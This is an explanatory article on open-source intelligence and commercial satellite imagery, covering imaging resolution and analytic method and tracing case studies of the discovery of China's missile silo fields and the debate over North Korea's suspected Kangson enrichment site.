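# Open-source intelligence, commercial satellite imagery and the erosion of state secrecy

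## The sources and methods of open-source intelligence

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is analysis based only on material that anyone may lawfully obtain, free or paid. Sources include satellite images, customs records, government tenders, building permits, news reports and social media posts. In *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age*, Krawec (2025) describes raw material, such as a photograph, as open-source information that becomes intelligence once someone has assessed it and drawn a conclusion. Governments do this work too. The United States has run a service for translating foreign broadcasts and newspapers since 1941, according to CSIS's *The IC’s New OSINT Strategy Gets the Basics Right*.

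Governments were once the only ones able to photograph other countries from space. An official of the US agency that analyzes satellite images recalled, in The Cipher Brief's *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Our Crowded Skies*, that in the 1980s the government had a monopoly on the images and on the people and tools needed to interpret them. Companies such as Planet, Airbus and Vantor (formerly Maxar) now sell images to almost anyone. University groups, think tanks, newsrooms and volunteers buy them or use free ones. Defense One's *Today, Everyone’s a Nuclear Spy* (2019) counted 17 major groups tracking illicit nuclear activity, with people ranging from a former weapons inspector to a coin dealer in Tennessee who mapped North Korea from home. The skill to interpret images has spread more slowly than access to them. Korda (2026), in *Eyes in the Sky*, writes that analysts can need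 years to learn where to look and what to look for, and that most of those outside government teach themselves.

### From Landsat to daily images

In 1960, CORONA became the first American spy satellite to return pictures, dropping its film in a capsule that an aircraft caught in midair. The public gained access to satellite images in 1972 with Landsat, a civilian US satellite whose pixels each covered 80 meters of ground, enough detail for mapping farmland and cities but of little use for finding weapons. Washington wanted to keep civilian images from becoming useful for that purpose. *Commercial Satellite Imagery and National Security* (Richelson, 2012) describes an early US policy that limited civilian satellites to a resolution of 33 feet (10 meters) or coarser.

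Foreign competition gradually weakened the policy. France launched SPOT-1 in 1986 with 10-meter black-and-white images, and within months outsiders were combining them with Landsat images to follow the Chernobyl reactor disaster. The Soviet Union then began selling photographs from its own military satellites. A 1992 US law allowed American companies to sell one-meter images, and a directive that President Clinton signed in March 1994 opened the way for them to compete abroad. The government kept the legal power to order licensed companies to withhold images, known as shutter control. IKONOS, the first high-resolution American commercial satellite, was launched in September 1999. After the September 11 attacks, the government bought all of IKONOS's capacity over Afghanistan, so that none of its pictures of the country were released without official approval.

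In *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology*, Pabian (2015) counted one commercial satellite with a resolution sharper than two meters in early 2000 and nearly 30 by 2015. Meanwhile, Google Earth had made high-resolution images free online. Pabian also reviewed predictions that researchers had made in 1990. The researchers correctly expected camouflage and mistakes by untrained analysts, but they did not foresee commercial images sharper than one meter and thought the cost would exclude all but a few users.

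Daily coverage came from large fleets of small satellites. According to NASA, Planet's Dove satellites photograph all of Earth's land nearly every day at a resolution of 3 meters, and its sharper SkySat satellites can photograph any chosen place several times a day at 50 centimeters. Korda writes that some fleets can image the entire globe daily at 50 centimeters, but NASA's description of SkySat suggests that daily coverage at that resolution is limited to selected places.

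### What an image can show

Resolution is the width of ground covered by one pixel of an image, so a smaller number means more detail. The number of pixels across an object is its width divided by the resolution:

pixels across = width of object ÷ resolution

At a resolution of 50 centimeters, a car 4.5 meters long spans nine pixels. At 10 meters, it is less than half a pixel long and at most changes the shade of a patch of road. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' remote sensing manual, *EM 1110-2-2907*, advises a resolution half the size of the feature sought, which puts two pixels across it. Two pixels are enough to detect an object, but identifying it takes many more because the analyst needs to see its outline. According to *Resolution Comparison* (Pike, 1997), an analyst can barely detect larger buildings at 10 meters, can recognize buildings but not see vehicles at 5 meters, and can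 identify buildings and recognize vehicles at 1 meter. Pike estimates that telling one type of vehicle from another takes a resolution of about 25 centimeters.

Revisit rate is how often a satellite or constellation can photograph the same place. It is an upper limit on how many usable images an analyst will have, since clouds spoil many optical images and high-resolution satellites mostly photograph what customers order. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 pair passes over the equator every five days and over middle latitudes every two or three, according to ESA's *SENTINEL-2 Mission Guide*.

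| | Free (about 10 m) | Medium (3 to 5 m) | High (under 1 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Sentinel-2 | Planet's Doves, 3 m | SkySat, 50 cm |
| Pixels across a 45 m reactor building | 4.5 | 15 | 90 |
| Pixels along a 4.5 m car | 0.45 | 1.5 | 9 |
| What an analyst can make out | Cleared land, new roads, large buildings | Shapes of buildings; vehicles as specks at best | Building details; vehicles by general class |
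| Revisit | 2 to 5 days | Nearly daily | Up to several times a day, to order |
| Rough price per square km | Nothing | About $5 or less | About $13 to several hundred dollars |

The prices are only a guide. SatSummit's directory *Satellite Providers* lists 1.5-meter SPOT images at about $5 per square kilometer and 50-centimeter Pléiades images at $13. The SPOT price suggests an upper limit for medium-resolution images, which are coarser. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives a commercial range of roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At $15, imaging 1,000 square kilometers once costs $15,000.

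Even with a sharp image, an analyst needs signatures to identify a facility. These are the visible or recorded features that mark a type of facility or activity. Coal-fired and nuclear power stations both have generator halls and power lines, for example, but only the coal-fired station has black heaps of coal beside long conveyors. Some signatures also reveal whether a plant is running. Kobayashi (2026), in *Satellite Image Analysis*, judged from periodic steam that a Chinese plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel had probably started up. The same test would fail at China's CFR-600 reactors, which Krawec uses as a worked example. They are cooled by liquid sodium and their stacks give off little or no visible vapor, so an analyst can't tell from clear air above them whether they are on. Krawec looked instead at water flowing out of the site into the sea.

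Signatures can also mislead analysts. Near Shiraz in Iran, a large round concrete foundation looked much like the early stages of the country's Arak reactor, but photographs posted online showed that it was the base of a 30-story hotel.

### Radar and heat

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellites can image the ground at night and through cloud, unlike optical satellites, because they send out their own radar pulses, which pass through cloud. The satellite records the echoes from many points along its path and combines them into one image. Metal edges reflect strongly, so fences and vehicles that an optical image barely shows can stand out. In coherent change detection, software compares the echoes from two passes along the same path and marks where the ground has changed, even if optical images from both dates show the same empty road. The comparison may show that something disturbed the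 road without showing whether it was a missile transporter or a road crew. Analysts also need separate training to read radar images, which do not look like photographs.

Thermal sensors record heat, so they can detect a warm building or warm water leaving an outlet, signs that a plant may be operating. But their resolution is coarse. Landsat's thermal pixels are 100 meters wide, and those of the South Korean satellite KOMPSAT-3A, which Pabian singled out in 2015 as a large advance, are 5.5 meters wide. Supply is also fragile. HotSat-1, a commercial satellite built for sharper thermal images, failed six months after its launch in 2023.

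### Records and posts

Customs records sometimes show who bought the equipment inside a building, which satellite images cannot. The most detailed records list the seller, buyer, product code, value and date, but many governments publish only national totals. Smuggled goods may never appear, and a declared buyer may be a shell company. Researchers can also compare the exporting and importing countries' records of the same trade, known as mirror trade data. A mismatch can reveal hidden trade, including diversion, which means sending goods to a buyer or country other than the one declared. It can also come from shipping costs, late entries or goods that passed through a third port, so researchers who trace AI chips this way have to rule those out first.

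Analysts also use shipping records to track movement. Large vessels broadcast their identity and position by radio, and anyone with a receiver can log their routes, but a crew can switch the transmitter off or send a false position.

A government that wants bids has to describe what it wants in a procurement notice. A tender can reveal a quantity, a site or a technical specification that no photograph would show, but it is evidence only of a plan to buy, and the delivery may never happen. Permits can give exact figures for generators or floor area, but what a company has built can also differ from what its permit allows. The Federation's data-center report advises against relying on permits or company announcements alone.

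Social media posts show things satellites miss, such as ground-level views, interiors or a convoy that passed between two overflights. Because posts may also be old, staged or mislabeled, analysts usually check them by geolocation, which means finding where a photograph or video was taken by matching its details to maps and images. David Schmerler, an analyst at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, has located North Korean sites by combining Google Earth and Kim Jong Un's public schedule with clues as small as the number of skylights in a room.

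### How an investigation runs

An investigation usually starts with a lead, such as a news report, a defector's account or a patch of fresh earth in a free image. The analyst searches for the place, compares images of it over time, looks for a second, independent source, and then states a conclusion with a degree of confidence. These steps overlap. To limit costs, analysts use "tipping and cueing", in which they watch a wide area in free or cheap images and buy a sharp one only where something has changed.

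A 2015 case followed all of these steps. An Iranian opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, claimed that a company called Matiran was hiding a uranium enrichment plant beneath its Tehran office. Jeffrey Lewis's team at the James Martin Center took the claim as its lead. Past satellite images showed no construction at the site when the plant was supposedly being built, and none of the ventilation or electrical substations found at known Iranian plants. A 3-D model indicated that the building was too small for the machinery. The opposition group's photograph of a lead door, offered as proof of radioactive material, came from a commercial website. The team then found a GPS track that a European technician had left on a public mapping site after visiting the office, and reached the technician by email. The team learned that Matiran made identity cards and regularly brought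 in foreign contractors.

The missing vents alone would have proved little, since a state can hide vents. The copied photograph and the visitor were stronger evidence because neither depended on reading a satellite image correctly. Even so, Pabian describes the conclusion only as "most likely."

That kind of wording is part of the method, but not all analysts use it the same way. Pabian ranks "suspect" as low confidence, "possible" as medium and "probable" as higher, and warns that readers will take an unlabeled conclusion as certain. Krawec recommends "possible," "probable" and "likely" without ranking them. The United Nations' *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* also sets standards for preserving online material that might be used as evidence in court, since its owner can delete it at any time.

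Open-source analysts rarely learn how accurate their estimates are. One exception came in 2010, when Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris of the Federation of American Scientists had estimated that the US stockpile held 5,100 warheads. Just before they published, the government declassified the actual number, 5,113. The estimate was impressively close, but the United States has public budgets and a freedom-of-information law, so the result doesn't show that estimates for more closed states are reliable. A year later, a Georgetown University professor and a group of students suggested that China had thousands more warheads than US intelligence had estimated, hidden in tunnels. The claim was wrong but still led to congressional hearings.

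### Concealment, warning and three kinds of secrecy

People under observation can respond with denial, which hides true signs, or deception, which supplies false ones. Iraq practiced denial at Tarmiya, a uranium enrichment site, by burying about 1.5 kilometers of high-voltage line so that no pylons led to it. Iran practiced deception at Natanz, where a false front resembling a plain warehouse covered the only vehicle entrance to the underground halls. Publishing a finding can also show the target what to hide. After Schmerler used objects in a photograph to measure a North Korean nuclear device and locate the room, the next warhead photograph was taken in an otherwise empty room, although Defense One notes that nobody knows whether Schmerler's work was the reason. Pabian considers such efforts "rarely completely successful," but that judgment is based on known cases, which exclude any site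 that nobody has found.

A state may conceal a fact from rival governments, conceal it from the public, or conceal its own intentions. These three kinds of secrecy can erode separately.

States lost secrecy from rival governments before they lost secrecy from the public, at least where the rival had satellites. By 1965 US intelligence had identified every Soviet center for producing the explosive material of nuclear weapons, but the public knew far less. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China’s missile program* points out that the Kennedy administration could keep the first days of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis quiet, in the middle of an election campaign, because it controlled the pictures. Commercial satellites have mainly eroded secrecy from the public. *Commercial Satellite Imagery Sheds Light Here and There* (Aftergood, 2008) was already relaying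 the observation that states now had to hide facilities from their own citizens as well as from other states. Purchased images also eroded states' secrecy from rival governments that had no spy satellites of their own.

Intentions are harder to determine. A row of launchers near a border could mean an exercise, a threat or an attack, and a sharper image will not show which. Analysts use indications and warning, the practice of watching a list of observable signs to foresee a hostile act or a new capability. For an invasion, the list might include field hospitals, fuel depots and canceled leave. Several signs together make an attack more plausible, but they may look the same whether a leader has decided to attack or is keeping the option open.

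## China's missile silo fields, found in 2021

In the summer of 2021, researchers using commercial and free satellite images found three fields in China's northern deserts where China was building silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). A silo is a hardened vertical shaft for storing and launching a missile. China had about 20 working ICBM silos at the time, and the three fields have room for 320. Until then, most outside experts had thought China was committed to "minimum deterrence," which means keeping just enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after an attack. The images couldn't show how many of the new silos would hold missiles.

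### The pattern from Jilantai

The search started from silos that analysts already knew. Korda recounts that Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists saw a short video of a military exercise on Chinese state television and matched it to satellite images of a site near Jilantai in Inner Mongolia. The site was in a training area of the Rocket Force, the branch of the Chinese military that operates land-based missiles. In *New Missile Silo And DF-41 Launchers Seen*, published by the federation in September 2019, Kristensen described a structure there that strongly resembled a silo. Crews had started building it under a roof in June 2018 and removed the roof the following May. The opening was 5 to 6 meters wide, compared with 8 to 9 meters for older silos at a test site, and it lacked the large exhaust vents that protect liquid-fueled missiles. Kristensen suggested that it was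 meant for a smaller, solid-fueled missile, which crews don't have to fuel before launch. More than 72 missile launchers had been in the area for training that spring, which left little doubt that the Rocket Force was using it.

By February 2021, Kristensen had counted at least 16 silos at Jilantai, spaced 2.2 to 4.4 kilometers apart. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *China's Expanding Missile Training Area*, he looked for new structures in free Sentinel-2 images and then examined them in sharper commercial ones. Crews had covered the newest silos with what looked like climate tents or inflated bubbles. Kristensen thought a couple of new silo clusters might follow at bases elsewhere in China. That estimate proved far too low, but other analysts could now look for similar covers.

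### Yumen

Decker Eveleth, an undergraduate at Reed College according to Core Memory, had been working with Jeffrey Lewis of the James Martin Center on a list of the Rocket Force's units. Webb (2021) writes in *Bouncy Castles of Death* that the team was looking into rumors that China was adding more than 100 ICBMs. After weeks of searching images of the northwestern desert, Eveleth and Lewis found about 120 construction sites near Yumen, in Gansu province. The Washington Post (2021) broke the story on June 30.

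*Chinese ICBM Silos* (Lewis and Eveleth 2021) describes a grid of sites about 3 kilometers apart, spread over roughly 700 square miles (1,800 square kilometers). Inflatable domes like those at Jilantai covered many of the sites. The images showed crews digging a circular pit at each site that had no dome yet. Trenches, presumably for communications cables, connected groups of ten sites to partly buried buildings that Lewis and Eveleth thought might be launch control centers.

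A single high-resolution image covers about 30 square miles, so covering the whole field once would take more than 20 images. Nobody outside government knew where to point the satellite. Planet's Dove satellites were already photographing the entire desert almost daily at 3-meter resolution, and Lewis and Eveleth think the discovery would have been impossible without that coverage.

The domes were large enough to stand out at that resolution. Shephard Media's *What's the reason behind China's ICBM silo building spree?* gives their width as 70 meters, and the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* estimates that the most common type covered 4,125 square meters.

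| | At 3 m (Planet's Doves) | At 10 m (Sentinel-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels across a 70 m dome | 70 ÷ 3 ≈ 23 | 70 ÷ 10 = 7 |
| Pixels filled by a 4,125 m² dome | 4,125 ÷ 9 ≈ 458 | 4,125 ÷ 100 ≈ 41 |
| Pixels across a 6 m silo lid | 6 ÷ 3 = 2 | 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6 |

In imagery with 3-meter pixels, a dome is 23 pixels across and has a recognizable outline. With 10-meter pixels it is only seven across and could be a warehouse, so an analyst would have to rely on the same patch turning up every 3 kilometers. A bare silo lid would be a speck at 3 meters and practically invisible at 10. The domes hid construction details from satellites, but they also made the sites much easier to find, because each one covered about 145 times the area of the lid beneath it.

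Lewis and Eveleth first said that construction had begun after February 2021. They then looked more closely at older images, found that it had begun in March 2020, and published a correction explaining that they had overlooked the earlier work. The first 11 shelters at Yumen, built between March and October 2020, were solid buildings, so anyone searching for domes could easily have missed them. The vast majority of the construction still took place after February 2021.

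### Hami and Ordos

Within six weeks of the Yumen story, researchers had announced two more fields. In late July, Korda and Kristensen reported one near Hami, about 380 kilometers northwest of Yumen, in the Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field*. They could see domes over 14 sites and preparations at 19 others, according to The War Zone's *China Increasing Its Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silos By A Factor Of Ten*. They expected about 110 silos in all, most of them at desert sites where work had not begun.

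The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a research institute of the US Air Force, made the third find, also from public images. In *PLA Likely Begins Construction of an Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silo Site*, Lee used free Sentinel-2 images from May to August 2021. The site is near Hanggin Banner, in the Ordos area of Inner Mongolia, and the Pentagon calls it the Yulin field. No Rocket Force unit was publicly known to be nearby, so Lee relied on the spacing, the pattern of digging and the domes, and called the site "likely" a silo field.

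| Field | Found by | Announced in 2021 | Silos in first estimate | Silos in 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | Eveleth and Lewis | June 30 | 120 | 120 |
| Hami | Korda and Kristensen | July 26 | About 110 (33 sites visible) | 110 |
| Ordos (Yulin) | Lee | August 12 | At least 29 | 90 |

The Ordos figure in the first estimate comes from *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021). By September, Kristensen and Korda (2021) could see about 40 silos there and warned that the field might grow. The silos at Hami form an almost perfect triangular grid, which helps explain why an early projection was so accurate. Those at Ordos are also about 3 kilometers apart but more randomly placed, so it was hard to predict the total from the first few.

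### Under the domes

Crews usually removed a dome after several months and finished the site in the open. By late 2021 they had uncovered more than 40 suspected silos, at least 29 of them at Yumen. High-resolution images showed what looked like a hatch on a mound of earth, small buildings beside it, and an access road with turns wide enough for a missile transporter. Work at Jilantai was further along. Images from there showed a six-meter-wide hole inside a wider, shallower one, and semicircular forms for building the silo walls. Images from the summer of 2021 also showed what appeared to be crews loading a missile there.

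Radar had been less useful. In July 2021 the company Capella Space took a radar image of one Yumen dome, but analysts could see little except the airlock's frame and some activity in the middle, where they expected the silo to be.

Winter temperatures around Jilantai fall below −25°C, cold enough to freeze and crack fresh concrete, and the deserts have sandstorms, so the domes alone were not evidence of a secret weapons project. The construction around them strengthened the case for silos. At Hami, crews were digging two groups of tunnels about 60 kilometers apart, and an underground cable appeared to connect one group to the silo grid. Hami and Ordos each had three large parallel tubes in trenches, joined by passages. The Federation's analysts suggested that these might store missile parts or serve as a command bunker, but stressed that they had no evidence for either use.

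All three identifications depended on the resemblance to Jilantai, so a mistake about Jilantai would have undermined them all. This made the earlier photographs of missile launchers there especially important. The Federation's analysts also warned of confirmation bias, particularly if relevant sites remained undiscovered.

### The wind-farm theory

Some people argued that the sites were wind farms. Godzilla, a user of a Chinese defense forum, made the most detailed case in *China Ballistic Missiles and Nuclear Arms Thread*. Godzilla divided the Yumen sites into a northern group of 50 and a southern group of 69 or 70, and matched them to two planned 200-megawatt wind farms in the area. Local turbines had rotors about 165 meters across, and a rule of thumb puts turbines at least 15 rotor widths apart. The minimum spacing would therefore be about 2,475 meters, which is close to the spacing at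 Yumen.

The wind farm theory was reasonable in the summer of 2021. It explained the number of sites, their spacing and their location, and there were turbines nearby. Futurism's *What's the carbon footprint of mutually assured destruction?* (2021) reported that James Lewis, a satellite imagery analyst, found them while studying the Yumen silos. The Federation's analysts agreed that builders might put some turbines between the silos, and pointed out that some American silos also have turbines close by.

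The wind farm theory became much less plausible once the domes came down and the images showed hatches. China also has many wind farms, so if builders used such domes for turbine foundations, analysts should have seen them all over the country, but the Federation's analysts had found no other dome complexes on that scale. They had also checked sites with a similar layout but shorter spacing, where sharper images showed much smaller structures for turbines.

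Pearls and Irritations' *The mirage of China's offensive nuclear strategy* later revived the claim and added two arguments. The first was that silo fields contradict Chinese doctrine, but this assumes the doctrine had not changed, which the discoveries called into question. The second was that strategic silos should be 10 kilometers apart. The silos at Jilantai are much closer together.

### How many missiles

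Lewis warned at once against reading 120 silos as 120 missiles. The War Zone's *Is China Reviving America's Cold War-Era "Shell Game" ICBM Deployment Strategy?* quotes Lewis as writing that the number "could very easily be 12." In a shell game, a country builds far more silos than missiles and moves the missiles around, so that an attacker has to target every silo. The United States planned one in the late 1970s, with 200 MX missiles and 4,600 shelters. The Soviet Union would have needed at least 4,600 warheads to be sure of destroying all the missiles, or 23 for each one. If Yumen held 12 missiles in 120 silos, an attacker would need at least ten warheads for each missile destroyed, compared with perhaps one if every silo were full.

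Lewis leaned strongly toward this explanation, while Eveleth was neutral. Both noted that the tight, regular layout looked more like the American MX plan than like China's older missile sites. China also had a history of similar deception. In the 1980s it reportedly studied the MX plan and then built shallow holes disguised as silos.

Kristensen and Korda objected that one large field would have been enough for a shell game. The objection isn't decisive, since every extra silo adds to the number of warheads an attacker needs. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy expert, suggested that China might start with a shell game and fill the silos over the years. To tell these plans apart, analysts would need to see missiles going into silos or moving between them, because empty silos look the same in either case.

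Some analysts also suspected that China wanted the fields to be seen. A shell game works only if the enemy can count the silos but can't tell which are full. Open desert and a regular grid make the silos easy to count, while a dome hides the details of the work. Kristensen had made a similar argument about Jilantai in 2019, when the Rocket Force lined up its launchers in the open as satellites passed overhead. But China also had practical reasons to build in the desert, which has room and is beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles. It could hardly have expected to hide 320 silos from American spy satellites anyway. Satellite images can't show whether it expected students to find them too.

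### The tunnel estimate of 2011

A decade earlier, the Georgetown University study of China's tunnels had made the kind of leap Lewis warned against. Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon strategist, led the students. The tunnels, which China built to protect its missiles, were 3,000 miles long, according to Georgetown University's *GU Students Help Discover China's Hidden Nuclear Tunnels*. Karber thought such a large network made little sense for a few hundred warheads and suggested that China could have as many as 3,000 warheads. Kristensen's estimate at the time was about 240.

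The students did find useful material, including a 400-page Rocket Force manual, according to DefenceTalk, but their inference from tunnels to warheads was flawed. Acton (2011), in *The "Underground Great Wall"*, illustrated the flaw with the MX plan, in which the United States was prepared to build 4,600 shelters for 200 missiles because it feared a surprise attack. A country with few warheads and a strong enemy may dig many tunnels because it can lose only a few warheads before it is unable to retaliate.

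The warhead numbers came from very weak sources. Lewis and a colleague, Gregory Kulacki, traced them for Arms Control Wonk's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011). Karber had relied on Chinese blog posts, which repeated an essay attributed to a student in Singapore. Much of the essay came from an anonymous 1995 post on Usenet, an early internet discussion network. Its writer had read only another user's summary of an article in a Hong Kong magazine. The magazine seems to have copied its figures from a 1986 article by an American.

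Checking Karber's figure of 3,000 warheads against China's supply of nuclear material would have shown that it was wrong. Kristensen calculated in *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons* that this many warheads would take 9 to 12 tons of plutonium. China was thought to have about 1.8 tons, a fifth of the minimum. The estimate has since risen to 2.9 tons, which is still less than a third of the minimum. Kristensen also found that the study had counted short-range missiles that carry conventional weapons. One supposed missile base near Kunming had roads too narrow for the launchers, and Kristensen thought it was probably a munitions depot. Analysts have made similar mistakes in identifying uranium enrichment plants.

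The 2021 researchers counted structures of a type they had already seen at a known missile site. Most of them did not infer the number of missiles from that count.

### What Washington already knew

US intelligence had probably seen the silo fields long before the public did. The Pentagon's 2020 report on China predicted an "expanded silo-based force," and in April 2021 the head of US Strategic Command, Admiral Charles Richard, told Congress of a "breathtaking expansion." But officials gave the public no details to support these claims. After the Hami find, Strategic Command came close to confirming the discoveries on Twitter.

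Two political scientists writing in Good Authority suggest that the U.S. government may have kept quiet earlier to protect its intelligence methods and to avoid domestic pressure for a tougher line on China. They point out that private groups now decided when the news came out. The Pentagon did not publish the location and layout of the three fields until December 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025).

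The US government had therefore probably known about the silo fields well before June 2021. The researchers revealed them to everyone else, which also meant that Washington could no longer keep what it knew secret. Many specialists outside government had not expected the buildup, and *Why the Experts Missed China's Nuclear Expansion* (Eveleth and Panda, 2026) discusses why.

### Loaded silos and warheads in 2026

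In December 2025, the Pentagon reported that China had "likely loaded" more than 100 of the new silos with DF-31-class missiles. The previous year's report had said only "at least some." Outside researchers have not been able to confirm the new figure. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) searched images from several companies and found no widespread loading at any of the fields, but crews could have loaded missiles when no commercial satellite was overhead. *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) adds that the Pentagon may be relying on informants or intercepted communications.

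In April and May 2024, the Federation's team saw covers, too low for loading missiles, over more than 30 silos at Yumen. US intelligence had reportedly found that corruption had left some silos with lids that didn't work properly, so the team concluded that crews were probably repairing or replacing the lids. The images alone would not have shown why the covers were there.

The Pentagon put China's stockpile in the "low 600s" through 2024 and expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Kristensen and colleagues estimate about 620, but their estimate is only partly independent because they can't reproduce the Pentagon's total from the forces they can observe unless they assign as many as 160 warheads to the new silos. In *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), they assign 150, about half the number they expect the silos to have eventually. Without those 150, their total would be 470. Most Chinese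 warheads are thought to be in storage, so a loaded silo may hold a missile without a warhead.

The number of warheads also depends on the type of missile. Lewis and Eveleth had expected the DF-41, which can carry up to three warheads by the Federation's current estimate, so 320 silos could hold up to 960 warheads. The Federation assumes one warhead for each DF-31, which gives 320. The Pentagon counts 550 ICBM launchers in China but only 400 missiles, so at least 150 launchers must be empty. The empty launchers could be part of a shell game, or China could still be producing missiles for its new silos.

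Official forecasts have been wrong in both directions. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020. The Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was in the low 200s. More recently, Schneider (2026) argues in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* that the Pentagon has underestimated China's growth. He quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, saying in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate." Kristensen and colleagues think China has enough nuclear material for roughly 1,000 warheads by 2030 but would have to produce more material to go far beyond that.

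Since early 2025, crews have been tunneling into a mountainous area beside what appears to be the Yumen headquarters, possibly to store warheads. In May 2026, Reuters reviewed images of more than 80 concrete pads near the silo fields in Xinjiang and Gansu, according to MyInd's *China building launch pads near nuclear missile silos, satellite images reveal* (2026). Analysts think some may be for mobile launchers. At Jilantai, the Rocket Force has built a new, shallower type of launcher that may hold several smaller missiles, according to the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *New Silo Type Built at 1st Test and Training District in Jilantai*.

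China has never officially explained the fields. In July 2021, its Foreign Ministry told the Associated Press that it was not aware of the situation at Hami. The state-run Global Times condemned the Yumen report, and Chinese military observers told the South China Morning Post that silos would be obsolete and too easy to attack. When reporters asked about the 100 loaded silos in December 2025, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian accused the United States of seeking a pretext to upgrade its own arsenal but did not directly address the details, according to The Edge Singapore. Kristensen and colleagues write that China has not denied building the fields and has "barely acknowledged" them. China may have come closest to acknowledging them in September 2025, when a military parade included a missile canister marked "DF-31BJ." The J probably stands for *jing*, or "well," the Chinese military's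 word for a silo.

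## North Korea's enrichment plants and missile bases, and a false alarm in Syria

A uranium enrichment plant is harder to identify from above than a missile silo because its gas centrifuges fit inside an ordinary factory building. These fast-spinning cylinders separate uranium-235, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, from the heavier and far more common uranium-238. Pipes link the centrifuges into groups called cascades, which raise the share of uranium-235 step by step. Reactor fuel needs about 4 percent uranium-235, and weapons need about 90 percent. The same plant can produce either, so an analyst who has identified one still can't tell from its roof what it is making.

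Analysts have to study North Korea from outside the country. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, has had no inspectors there since 2009 and relies on satellite images and open sources, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). Outsiders last saw a centrifuge hall in November 2010, when North Korea showed a Stanford University group about 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon, its main nuclear center. Siegfried Hecker, who was on that visit, and Robert Carlin, a former State Department official, describe it in *A Closer Look at North Korea’s Enrichment Capabilities and What It Means* (2024), published by 38 North, a website that specializes in North Korea. The group concluded that North Korea had to have centrifuges elsewhere, since it couldn't have built that plant without first testing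 linked machines. Analysts therefore expected a second plant long before anyone outside government had a location for it.

### Finding Kangson

In May 2018 David Albright, president of the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, published the name of a suspected enrichment plant, "Kangsong," but did not know its exact location. *Revisiting Kangsong* (Albright 2018) traces the information to a defector who had worked near the site but did not claim to have worked in it. South Korea had passed the claim to allied governments by about 2016 without judging whether it was true.

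At the end of June, press reports revealed that US intelligence called the site Kangson. Jeffrey Lewis's team at the James Martin Center recognized this as the Japanese colonial-era name for Chollima, a town near Pyongyang, and began searching there. They ruled out buildings that appeared in North Korean propaganda footage of leaders inspecting factories in the area, which left only one large facility. Ankit Panda announced the find in July in *Revealing Kangson, North Korea’s First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (The Diplomat, 2018).

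Panda's article stated as fact that the site was an enrichment plant, but Lewis told Panda that "we can't say whether it is, or is not, an enrichment plant." The article's certainty came largely from an anonymous US government source, who confirmed that this was the place US intelligence called Kangson. Lewis's team had started from that name, so the confirmation showed that they had found the right building but added no new evidence about whether it held centrifuges.

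Governments disagreed about that too. One told Albright that the building was not consistent with a centrifuge plant. Another had given him a list of four places where defectors had reported enrichment, and Kangson wasn't on it. In August 2018 the IAEA wrote that the site's size and infrastructure were "not inconsistent with" enrichment, which Albright considered a weak endorsement.

The timing of the construction was more suggestive. Governments track what North Korea buys abroad, and Albright reports that these purchases peaked in 2002 and 2003, when it sought enough parts for 8,000 to 12,000 centrifuges. The Kangson hall went up at about the same time. The purchases made it likely that North Korea had an enrichment plant somewhere, though not necessarily in this building.

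### Factory or enrichment plant

Critics soon offered other explanations for the same features. Michael Madden, in 38 North's *Much Ado About Kangson* (2018), thought the building was probably an extension of a missile factory two miles away. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director general of the IAEA, made the most detailed case in 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020). He thought the building was a workshop that made centrifuge parts.

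| Feature | As evidence of enrichment | As evidence of something else |
|---|---|---|
| Main hall, 110 by 50 m | Room for about 6,000 centrifuges on one floor | The missile factory nearby has larger buildings |
| No snow on the roof in eight winter images | Machinery gives off heat all year | Any busy workshop does the same |
| Perimeter wall about 1 km long, with housing inside | Protects secret work and isolates the staff | Scores of North Korean plants have fences and housing |
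| Monument and mural | A leader visited, but state media kept it quiet | Common at North Korean factories |
| Trucks in images from 2009 to 2017 | Deliveries of uranium and equipment | Too many for a working centrifuge plant |
| Two rows of windows | Possibly two floors of centrifuges | Offices or workshops on an upper floor |

Most of the features in the table could belong to either kind of site. Security was also ambiguous. Madden saw no gate or checkpoint on the access road from the highway, whereas the missile factory had outer checkpoints and a reinforced main gate. But Daily NK's *Kangson conundrum* points out four anti-aircraft positions around Kangson, though these could equally protect the other military sites in the area.

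Heinonen's strongest arguments concerned what an enrichment plant needs. Centrifuges usually stand on concrete pads that weigh several hundred kilograms and dampen vibration. The pads would be too heavy for an upper floor, and putting delicate machines beneath a heavy floor would be unwise because an earthquake could bring it down. The type of centrifuge North Korea was thought to use also needs a steady temperature. Yongbyon's plant has visible cooling units, but neither Heinonen nor Albright could find any serving the Kangson building. Albright saw what might have been cooling towers about 100 meters away, but no visible pipe led from them to the hall.

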